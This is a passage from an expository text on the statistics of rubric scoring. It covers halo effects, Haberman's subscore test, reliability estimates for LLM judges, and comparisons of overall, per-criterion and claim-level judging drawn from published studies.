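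Random error lowers correlations, and a standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. Here both reliabilities are 0.5, so the correlation of 0.3 between raters becomes 0.6, an estimate of how strongly the qualities themselves are correlated. The same correction turns the correlation of 0.6 within one rater into 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1 and suggests that the two scores share errors. Comparing the two correlations doesn't reveal impressions that both raters share, such as a liking for a confident tone. Two calls to the same LLM judge are likely to share such impressions, so they are a poor substitute for two raters.

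### Haberman's test

An evaluator needs to know whether a criterion score is worth reporting, whatever makes the scores correlate. Exam boards face the same choice with subscores, the marks for separate sections of a test. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed comparing how accurately the subscore and the total each estimate a candidate's true subscore, which is the average the candidate would get over many equivalent versions of the section. If the total gives the better estimate, the subscore is not worth reporting separately by this test.

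The measure of accuracy is the share of squared error that a score removes, compared with assigning every candidate the average. For the subscore, this share equals its reliability, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions. For the total, the formula is:

share of error removed = (correlation of true subscore with true total)² × reliability of total

Suppose the subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has one of 0.90. If the true subscore and true total correlate at 0.95, using the total to estimate the true subscore removes 0.95² × 0.90, or 0.81, of the error. The subscore itself removes only 0.70, so the exam board should not report it. If the correlation is 0.75, the total removes only 0.51 and the subscore is worth reporting. With these reliabilities, the two scores estimate the true subscore equally well at a correlation of 0.88.

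A test's total score can estimate a section's true score better than the section's own score, or subscore, because the total draws on more questions. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) illustrates this with a test for prospective primary school teachers, which has 30 questions in each of four subjects. The table shows the share of error removed by each subscore, the total, and a weighted combination of the two.

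| Subject | Subscore | Total | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics subscore passes the test for carrying separate information. An invented candidate, Mary, scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but her total is close to average. Her estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 based on the subscore and 18.3 based on the total, so a report without the subscore would hide her weakness in mathematics.

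For a rubric, the test treats each criterion score as a subscore. It shows whether the score adds information, but not whether a halo effect is the cause when the score adds none.

### How often subscores pass

Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 tests in use. In 16 of them, no subscore added information beyond the total score, although several of those tests reported subscores. In the other nine, which averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, only some subscores did. Sinharay's simulations suggest that, to add information, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for measurement error.

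Short sections can give misleading profiles. Sinharay and colleagues split the teachers' test into three versions with ten questions per subject. On the first version, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, but only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science on the second. Another 373 scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, and just 49% of them did better in science on the second. The mathematics questions were easier on average, which accounts for some of the difference between the two percentages. Science scores on the first version correlated at 0.42 with science scores on the second, but at 0.50 with the second version's total for both subjects.

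A rubric often provides only one score per criterion, so it starts out less reliable than these exams. Extra raters can make up for this. If raters agreed on a criterion only as well as the readers of college papers in the 1961 study agreed on grades, with a correlation of 0.31, the average of five raters would have a reliability of 0.69. Averaging a model's scores over hundreds of benchmark questions also makes the criterion scores more reliable, but it makes the total more reliable too. Sinharay and colleagues call it a common misconception that averaging many people's subscores makes them worth reporting.

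An evaluator who has run a pilot can estimate the result before collecting more scores. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, used simulations to derive this approximation:

value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × (reliability of subscore) − 0.67 × (corrected correlation with the rest of the test)

A ratio above 1 means the subscore is worth reporting. In a medical training exam, one subscore had a reliability of 0.86 and a corrected correlation of 0.41, which gives a ratio of 1.3. Another had values of 0.59 and 0.82, which give 0.9. Feinberg and Wainer report that the equation and Haberman's calculation lead to the same decision for all 12 subscores in two exams, but they do so only after rounding. By Haberman's calculation, four of the 12 are worth reporting, and for two of those the equation gives 0.99 and 0.98. The equation is good enough to rule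 out clearly weak criteria but not to settle close cases. For those, *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to use standard statistical tests to decide whether a subscore has added value.

### Where the reliability figures come from

Haberman's test depends on accurate reliabilities, and a common way of calculating them suits LLM judges badly. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten yes-or-no items. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known. KR-20, a measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it, was 0.52 for both the judge's marks on 180 answers and the correct marks. Treating KR-20 as the judge's reliability would therefore give a perfect marker the same poor rating.

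KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that got 4.72% of items wrong, the rate measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, could have a KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68. Clustered errors can also raise KR-20. It would have averaged 0.47 if the real judge's errors had been independent, but they clustered within answers and questions, which raised it to 0.52. Halo would also raise KR-20, because a mistaken impression that affects every item makes the item scores more consistent.

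An evaluator can avoid misleading reliability estimates by calculating reliability from the agreement between independent raters on the same mix of outputs that the rubric will later score. A pilot that mixes very weak and very strong models makes every criterion look highly reliable and makes the criteria look more alike than they would among ten strong models.

### Residual halo

To measure halo more directly, researchers estimate what score each judge should give on each criterion and examine the errors that remain. Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, which in simplified form is:

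log-odds of the next score up = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − step difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio: the chance of the higher score divided by the chance of the score just below it. The step difficulty lets some steps on the scale be harder to reach than others. A residual is the difference between the actual score and the model's prediction. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria.

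Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give two essays 120 on each of five criteria. If the judge instead gives the first essay 160 and the second 80 on every criterion, the residuals rise and fall together, as they would under halo. A mix of 160s and 80s within each essay wouldn't produce that pattern. A judge who is equally harsh on every essay doesn't show halo, because the model accounts for severity separately.

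Sunkavalli had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its five official criteria. Residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. How separate the criterion scores are therefore depends a good deal on the choice of judge.

Whether LLM judges show more halo than people is less clear. Sunkavalli first compared the judges with trained raters of English-language essays from ASAP, a public collection of student writing. Those raters' halo averaged 0.148, and the judges exceeded it by slightly more than the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set before collecting data. But the judges and the people had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the two ASAP sets on the same criteria as the people and analyzed both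 groups in one statistical model, where the people showed more halo than the judges.

| Essays | People, modelled alone | People, modelled with LLM judges | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the higher-halo human rater. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second comparison might not have been run if the first had found no excess.

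The human figures rose sharply although the people's scores had not changed, probably because the model estimates each essay's quality from everyone's scores. When the model includes only two people, an opinion they share about an essay becomes part of its estimated quality. When 11 LLM judges are added, the estimate mostly reflects the LLMs' scores, and the same shared opinion appears as a residual on every criterion. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the people. More generally, residual halo includes any opinion of the whole essay that differs from the consensus, even a well-founded one.

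### When an overall prompt predicts criterion scores better

Bannò and colleagues found another sign that criterion scores can carry little information about individual criteria. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which 80 trained raters had scored overall and on ten criteria. They kept the 12 raters whose scoring was most consistent with a Rasch model and calculated average scores adjusted for rater severity. They then asked three language models for an overall score and, in separate prompts, for a score on each criterion.

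The table shows rank correlations with the human averages for three of the criteria. The first figure in each cell is for the prompt about that criterion and the second is for the overall prompt. The last row uses one human rater chosen at random for each essay.

| Rater | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.848 / 0.927 | 0.810 / 0.921 | 0.340 / 0.910 |
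| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.753 / 0.738 | 0.769 / 0.764 | 0.457 / 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.814 / 0.758 | 0.824 / 0.771 | 0.554 / 0.724 |
| One person | 0.737 / 0.763 | 0.723 / 0.762 | 0.696 / 0.750 |

GPT-4.1's overall score was a better guide to each of the three criteria than its score from the prompt for that criterion. For the other two models, the criterion-specific score was the better guide to complexity and logicality, though the difference was tiny for Qwen.

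The human averages help explain this, because the overall scores correlated with the three criterion scores at 0.976 to 0.993. A judge that ranked the essays well overall would therefore also rank them well on each criterion. The raters gave the overall score first, which may have influenced their other scores, and averaging across 12 people would not remove that influence if they shared it. The table therefore shows that a high rank correlation with human criterion scores is weak evidence that a judge can tell the criteria apart, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 judges complexity badly.

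Bannò and colleagues propose testing whether a judge finds the same relative strengths and weaknesses within each essay as people do. They first put all ten criteria on a common scale by measuring each score in standard deviations from that criterion's average. For each essay, they then subtract each criterion's score from the essay's average across the criteria. A criterion counts as a weakness if this gap is at least one standard deviation of the gaps for that criterion. For example, if an essay averages 0.8 but scores 0.5 for accuracy, the gap is 0.3. If the gaps for accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.2, accuracy is a relative weakness, even though the essay is above average for accuracy.

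Bannò and colleagues measured success with a score from 0 to 100 that penalises false alarms more than misses. Random guessing gets about 12. For weaknesses, GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7, one person 31.4, Llama 30.9 and Qwen 28.3. For strengths, Llama averaged 35.6, one person 34.6, and the other two models about 32. The researchers conclude that language models tend to be better at finding weaknesses and people at finding strengths. The averages give this only limited support, since two of the three models were worse than one person at finding weaknesses, and Llama was slightly better than one person at finding strengths. The person also had an advantage, having been one of the 12 raters whose scores formed the standard. Two people together scored higher on average than all the models.

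Even the best of these scores is low, partly because differences between criteria are hard to measure. If two criteria have equal spread and independent errors, the reliability of the difference between them is:

(average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If two criterion scores each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.70, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.33. A profile of criterion scores can therefore be unreliable even when each score is fairly reliable.

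### Criterion scores that do not explain the verdict

Halo makes criterion scores follow the overall impression, but some LLM judges give criterion scores that resemble one another and still don't explain the judges' overall verdicts. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. Four LLM judges compared models' answers with a baseline model's answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93. The five criteria behaved almost like one, which the researchers call factor collapse.

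*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same benchmark, found less overlap between criteria. GPT-4o's scores for correctness, completeness and style largely moved together, but conciseness was fairly separate and safety was almost unrelated to the rest. Neither analysis can separate halo from real links between the qualities. Feuer and colleagues also point out that some criteria may not suit the questions. A judge has little basis for a safety score when the user wants help with a spreadsheet.

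To test whether the verdicts followed the criteria, Feuer and colleagues fitted a formula to predict each judge's overall verdict from its own five criterion scores. They tried a weighted sum and a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores, and kept the better result.

| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
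| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained part as a failure to follow the rubric. Some of it probably is, especially for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but it could have other causes. The prompt included an instruction to consider how much each criterion should count in the question's subject area. A judge that followed it would use different weights for different questions, which a single formula can't capture. Any randomness in the verdicts also adds to the unexplained share, and so could the software's recording of no preference when it could not read a judge's answer. These judges are all well behind the best models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

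The problem isn't visible in the benchmark's published ranking. After the researchers converted verdicts into ratings for whole models, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation in those ratings. Averaging over hundreds of questions can legitimately remove random error, so the ranking may still be right. But the ranking doesn't show that the criterion scores explain why the judge preferred a particular answer.

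### Separate calls for each criterion

The simplest remedy for halo in an LLM judge is to score each criterion in a separate call, so that earlier scores are not in the prompt. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo decreased for five of the six judges. The experiment was small and exploratory. Lower halo also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, since adding random noise to every score would reduce halo too.

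Scoring five criteria separately takes five calls, each of which processes the whole output again. The expense is modest for short texts. All 110,571 calls in Sunkavalli's study cost about $460. Separate calls may also be of little use to an evaluator who only wants to rank models, since Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the raw scores considerably but not the ranking. Separate calls do not guarantee distinct scores either. Bannò and colleagues used separate prompts for each criterion, and GPT-4.1's results on individual criteria were still weak.

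### Separate raters for each criterion

With human raters, the equivalent is to give each person one criterion and more outputs. In *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which each person scores a few job or university applicants on every criterion. They expected specialised raters to judge an applicant's standing better because they see more applicants. In an experiment, 200 online workers saw applicants' numerical scores and guessed which fifth of a pool of 1,000 each applicant belonged to. Those who saw five applicants were off by 1.14 fifths on average, and those who saw 20 were off by 0.84.

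The workers saw only numbers, so the experiment provides evidence about learning a scale but not about the halo effect. Wang and colleagues also suggest that specialised raters would be less biased because they would not see irrelevant information about applicants, but they did not test this. The benefit would be smaller for AI answers than for applications whose documents can be separated, because a person checking accuracy has to read the answer and can still be swayed by its fluent style. Specialisation only stops their opinion of its accuracy from affecting the clarity score.

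Assigning different criteria to different raters does not always reduce the harm from a prejudiced rater. Suppose two raters share the work and one marks down applicants from a particular group. If each rater scores half the applicants on every criterion, some members of the group suffer the full penalty and others none. If each rater scores all the applicants on one criterion, the whole group suffers a smaller penalty. In Wang and colleagues' mathematical model, either arrangement could be better at finding the best applicant, depending on how much applicants differed and which criteria the prejudice affected.

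The main drawback of using specialists, who each score one criterion, is the extra reading time. At 20 seconds per score, one person needs under 12 minutes to read a ten-minute report and score five criteria, while five specialists need a total of almost 52 minutes. A rater who scores every criterion can also stop early when an applicant clearly fails the first one. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, this saved a lot of work with little loss of accuracy when the criteria were highly correlated. Using specialists also prevents an evaluator from comparing one person's criterion scores with that person's overall verdict, which is necessary to detect disagreement about how to weight the criteria. A reasonable compromise is to use specialists on a sample and check whether their criterion scores correlate less than those of people who score everything.

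### Merging criteria or borrowing from the total

If two criteria remain almost indistinguishable when different people score them, the evaluator should consider merging them. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of combining "Physics: theory" and "Physics: applications" into "Physics". If two scores measure the same thing with independent errors and each has a reliability of 0.60, their average has a reliability of 0.75, but it gives a less specific diagnosis. Expert opinion that the criteria differ is not enough reason to score them separately. For iSkills, a test of computer and information skills, a committee identified seven areas of performance, but a factor analysis found only one underlying ability, and the test now reports a single score.

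An evaluator who wants to keep separate scores can instead adjust each one towards the value predicted from the total. For Mary's mathematics score, the weighted combination of subscore and total gives 14.4, which lies between the two separate estimates. In the teachers' test, such combinations were more accurate than either score alone in all four subjects, but they are harder to explain because a candidate's mathematics score then depends partly on science. They also make the criterion scores more alike. An evaluator should use them only after dealing with halo, because otherwise adding the total puts the same general impression back into every score.

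Criteria for rare failures need a separate test. If none of the 200 answers in a pilot is unsafe, any differences between their safety scores are just noise, and the safety score will fail Haberman's test. The evaluator should keep the safety criterion on the form anyway and test it on answers that include known safety failures.

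## Asking a language model for one score or for several

Scoring each criterion in a separate call can reduce halo in an LLM judge, but scores with less halo are not necessarily closer to people's scores. Four studies from 2026 compare ways of dividing a judge's work. Their results look contradictory, largely because the studies measure the judges against different standards.

### How an LLM judge produces a score

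A language model writes text in small units called tokens, such as words, parts of words or digits. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To use the model as a judge, an evaluator writes a prompt that contains the user's request, the answer under review, a scale or rubric, and instructions for formatting the reply. The model continues the text with a reply, and a program extracts the score from it.

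| Set-up | What the judge returns | Calls for one answer and five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | One score | 1 |
| All criteria together | Five scores | 1 |
| One criterion at a time | One score per call | 5 |
| Claim by claim | A verdict on each statement in the answer | 1 to list the claims, then 1 per claim |

Claim-by-claim judging divides the answer instead of the rubric. It resembles FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a long text into single facts and checks each one against a source. In a version that uses less compute, the judge lists the claims, marks each one and then gives a verdict, all in one call.

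### Overall scores and yes-or-no questions

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested the first three set-ups with two judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the study used InfoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions. Three experts had rated 250 outputs overall from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions written for each instruction. If the instruction asked for a short formal email, one question might be whether the email is formal.

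The researchers compared the judges' overall scores with the experts' overall scores, and the judges' yes-or-no answers with the experts'. The table shows Kendall's tau.

| Set-up | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, with three scored examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| One call per question | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| One call per question, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
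| All questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Overall scores did better than the yes-or-no format for both judges, though the gain from adding examples to the overall scoring was not statistically significant. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the yes-or-no format does worse because the share of "yes" answers weights every question equally, whereas a person giving an overall rating may treat one broken instruction as fatal and another as trivial. The experts' own ratings support part of this explanation, since the tau between their overall scores and their shares of "yes" answers was only about 0.53 to 0.55.

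But a bias towards "yes" explains the table better than missing weights do. The researchers inspected the outputs and found that when all the questions shared a call, the judges' probabilities leaned heavily towards "yes". A judge that answers "yes" to nearly everything cannot separate good outputs from bad ones. Equal weighting would affect the experts' answers and the judge's answers alike, and it cannot explain the fall from 0.464 to 0.167, since the questions were the same.

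Tau also has a lower maximum for yes-or-no answers, because they contain many ties and the version used in this study penalises ties that appear in only one of the two rankings. Suppose experts answer "yes" half the time, and a judge's probabilities all differ, with every "yes" given a higher probability than every "no". Tau would be only 0.71. The maximum would be 0.57 with 80% "yes" answers, and 0.89 for a five-point scale whose levels are equally common. Some of the gap between 0.536 and 0.464 may therefore come from the scale.

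The essay results were mixed. Huynh and colleagues used three writing tasks from ASAP, for which different people had given the overall scores and the criterion scores. On the first task, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with people's at a tau of 0.437. With separate calls, the correlation was higher for four of the five criteria (0.452 to 0.497) and lower for conventions (0.362). On the other two tasks, the correlations for overall scores were 0.695 and 0.629, each higher than those for all four criteria on the same task.

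The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the prompts. A rater using the first task's overall rubric must weigh many things at once, so splitting it simplifies the work. The other two rubrics are already simpler. This explanation fits GPT-4o's results but not Llama's. On the first task, Llama's overall scores matched people's better (0.576) than any of its criterion scores from separate calls did. Three tasks are also too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of their other differences.

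Separate calls helped Llama much more consistently than GPT-4o. Of the 13 criterion scores across the three tasks, Llama agreed significantly better with people on 11 when each criterion had its own call, and on none when the criteria shared a call. GPT-4o did better with separate calls on six and worse on four.

Adding context and three scored essays to the separate calls often made a larger difference than separating the calls did. It raised GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 criteria, with tau for word choice rising from 0.452 to 0.554. Switching from shared to separate calls never changed GPT-4o's essay results by that much. The same additions significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three criteria of the first task, so an evaluator should test examples on the judge that will use them.

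### Splitting an answer into claims

If a judge that works claim by claim also gets more detailed instructions, nobody can tell which of the two improved its verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, therefore gave the overall judge instructions of comparable detail. Each judge compared an answer with a reference answer and called it supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang tested four designs, all in a single call:

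- The judge lists the claims in the answer and checks each against the reference.
- The judge follows a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.
- The judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- The judge lists both sets of claims.

The answers came from three question collections, 400 from each. In TruthfulQA, the bad answers were mostly common misconceptions. In ASQA, whose questions can be read in several ways, and QAMPARI, whose questions have a list of answers, the bad answers contained only half of what the reference did. The table gives the range of accuracy, in per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

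| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 96.3–97.8 | 55.0–77.8 | 92.8–97.5 |
| Overall rubric | 93.0–97.0 | 69.8–85.0 | 99.3–99.8 |
| Claims in the reference | 95.5–98.5 | 86.8–97.5 | 99.5–99.8 |
| Both sets of claims | 96.8–98.0 | 75.5–90.0 | 98.3–99.3 |

Listing an answer's claims can reveal false statements but not missing ones. Suppose the reference says when Congress passed an amendment and when the states ratified it, and the answer gives only the second date. The judge is likely to call the answer supported because every claim in it is correct. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half-answers as partial when it listed the answer's claims and 87% when it listed the reference's claims instead. The overall rubric mentioned completeness and the main claim-listing prompt did not, which could have favoured the overall rubric. However, adding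 completeness to the claim-listing prompt did not close the gap in a smaller test with two Claude models.

Checking the reference's claims took 28% to 29% more tokens than the overall rubric on ASQA, a modest increase for the gain in accuracy. However, the test suited this design unusually well, because Zhang made the partial answers by leaving out half of the reference's content, and the design checks for exactly that kind of omission. The supported answers were exact copies of the reference, and every design identified nearly all of them.

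Zhang then labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ones as supported, because nothing in them was false. All three judges agreed with these labels more often when listing the answer's claims than when using the overall rubric, by one or two answers out of 60. Checking the reference's claims came last. One person's labels and such small gaps cannot establish which design is best, but they suggest that the ranking depends on whether "supported" means that an answer contains nothing false or that it leaves nothing out. The evaluator has to choose between these two criteria before choosing how to split the work. The study also leaves open whether a separate call for each claim would do better.

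### Longer rubrics and newer judges

Essay scoring seems at first to favour a single overall score. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS on three essay collections, measuring agreement by a weighted kappa that penalises large misses heavily. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 for overall scores on ASAP 2.0, 0.41 for three criteria on DREsS and 0.32 for six criteria on ELLIPSE.

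These figures come from different essays, scored by different people on different scales, so the format may not have lowered them. Harshness also explains part of the gap. Weighted kappa falls when a judge is consistently too severe, even if it ranks the essays correctly. With the prompts that gave those results, Llama 3.1 70B scored ELLIPSE essays 0.66 points too low on average and ASAP essays only 0.05 points too low. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating such offsets from a small set of essays that people have scored, then correcting for them.

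Giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric instead of a short instruction raised its kappa for overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60, but lowered its kappa for criterion scores from 0.32 to 0.24 on ELLIPSE and from 0.41 to 0.39 on DREsS. The full ELLIPSE rubric put 30 paragraphs in one prompt, one for each of five levels on each of six criteria. Extra detail may have helped GPT-4o in Huynh and colleagues' study because each call dealt with one criterion and the additions included scored essays.

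In both studies, judges had particular trouble scoring language. Kucia and colleagues' judges were especially harsh on grammar and conventions, and in Huynh and colleagues' essays, agreement was lowest on conventions or language for every task. Changing the number of calls may do little to improve scoring on these criteria if the judge penalises small slips that people overlook.

Newer models seem less sensitive to whether they judge criteria separately or in one call. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' faster and cheaper ranges. Each model judged nine sets of outputs twice, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in one call. Both times it gave a verdict on every criterion, so the study does not test a single overall score.

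Three judges and nine sets give 27 comparisons. The two methods' accuracy was within five percentage points in 16 of them, seven were inconclusive, and four showed significant differences, two in each direction. Only two differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and both favoured reading the whole rubric. Both were on ELLIPSE, where Luna's exact agreement with people rose from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%. Both judges had been too harsh and were less harsh with the whole rubric.

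Two of the nine sets used yes-or-no criteria, for chemistry answers and for chatbots' replies to health questions. All six comparisons on these sets were within five points, and none showed the drop to 0.167 that Huynh and colleagues found. The newer judges reason before they answer, which may keep them from answering "yes" to every criterion. The outputs and the measure of agreement also differed, so the age of the models is only a likely explanation.

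Two formats can be similarly accurate and still produce many different verdicts. Switching from a separate call for each criterion to one call for the whole rubric changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. But when the researchers repeated the same whole-rubric request for about a tenth of the outputs, 14%, 7% and 12% of the verdicts changed, so roughly half of the apparent effect of the format was ordinary inconsistency. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, probably because a judge writes out its reasoning for each criterion either way.

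The four studies do not support the idea that splitting a judgment reliably brings an LLM judge closer to human judgments. Splitting helped when it directed the judge to something it would otherwise miss, as with the missing halves of Zhang's answers. It also helped when an older judge lost accuracy by answering many questions in one reply. An evaluator who wants to rank outputs should compare every set-up's final ranking with the same human verdicts, because agreement on overall scores can't be compared with agreement on yes-or-no answers to decide which ranking is better.

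### Reading the probabilities behind a score

A judge that writes "3" may have given that score a probability of 99% or 40%. Many companies let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. An evaluator can use these to report either the mode, which is the score with the highest probability, or the mean, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
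|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Answer Y | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 |

The modes are tied, but the means put X ahead. Huynh and colleagues used means of this kind for all their judges' scores.

Wang and colleagues, who devised the added-mass measure of division described earlier, compared the mean with the mode on pairs of answers for which people had identified the better one. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without explaining itself, using the mean raised its accuracy on the RewardBench collection from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

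Most of the gain came from pairs in which the modes tied. GPT-4o's modes tied in 17% of the pairs, and the means picked the right answer in 72% of those. Llama's modes tied in 35%, and the means were right in 69% of those. When the modes differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. Taking the mean therefore recovers slight preferences that a whole-number score loses.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the judge writes a short explanation before its score. The explanation narrowed the spread of probabilities in every setting they measured. For GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench, the standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. With this narrower spread, the mean's advantage over the mode fell from 4.0 percentage points to 2.3.

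Before a judge writes its assessment, the probabilities it gives each score can reflect several assessments it might make, but afterwards the score mostly follows from the text it wrote. Suppose a judge would write a favourable assessment ending in 4 in 60% of runs and a critical one ending in 2 in the other 40%. In either case, the final score might have a probability of 99%, even though another run could end differently. An evaluator who wants both the explanation and the spread of scores can run the judge several times and keep every score, though this takes several times as much computation.

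Explanations often reduced accuracy as well. When the judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, accuracy was higher without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But the small models generally needed the explanation when they had to name the better of two answers directly. The accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench without it. These 2024-era models wrote brief explanations, so the result may not hold for newer ones trained to reason at length.

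### A judge's uncertainty and a divided public

The probabilities are not a reliable forecast of how people would vote, because a judge's uncertainty can differ from the amount of disagreement among people. A judge might give 50% each to "accurate" and "inaccurate" for an answer about an obscure battle, while historians who looked it up might all agree. A judge could also be almost certain that a joke deserves 4 out of 5, even though half the public might find it tasteless.

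Wang and colleagues tested whether the standard deviation of a judge's probabilities for an item correlates with the standard deviation of people's ratings. On HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's rank correlations were 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and 0.32 for coherence, but almost zero for complexity and verbosity. Llama 3.1 8B's were lower for the first three and also near zero for the other two. On MT-Bench, the correlations were between 0.14 and 0.27 in most settings. A wide spread in the judge's probabilities is therefore weak evidence that people may disagree, too weak to identify the items they disagree on.

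The judges' scores also rarely split into two groups. On the nine-point scale, the average added-mass measure was at most 0.04, while a panel split evenly between 1 and 5 scores 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 99, the averages rose to between 0.36 and 0.44, but this was largely an artefact of the judges' bias towards round numbers. In one test, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and 0.002 to each adjacent number, so peaks on such a scale would mostly reflect this bias towards numbers like 75 and 80.

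Model scores may also be less accurate when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". Scores from LLM judges and reward models followed the average human rating less closely on the answers that raters disagreed about most. The researchers conclude that the models match human ratings poorly on such answers.

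Some of this drop would occur with any judge. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3, so the most contested answers tend to have similar averages. When the averages vary so little, their correlation with a judge's scores falls even if the judge's errors are no larger than usual. The study also did not measure the judges' uncertainty, so it cannot show whether they were less sure of their scores for contested answers.

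Combining several models is a poor substitute for a panel of people. In all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. One of the models, Jev, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The researchers examined its 12 most confident errors in each set. In the six sets with several human raters per item, 62 of these 72 errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. Across all seven sets, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

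An "error" here is a mismatch with the raters' rounded average, which models can more easily miss when the raters are split. Many items in these sets also divided people to some extent, so the figure of 62 does not prove that division causes confident errors. But four models can clearly agree on an item that divides people, with at least one model very confident.

An evaluator can ask a judge directly how people's answers would divide. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to do this for 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Lail measured the error by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. By the same measure, two random halves of the 100 people differed by 0.158 on average. The judge's average error was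 about three times as large, roughly the error of predicting a 74% to 26% split when people divided evenly. Its stated confidence still averaged above 90 out of 100.

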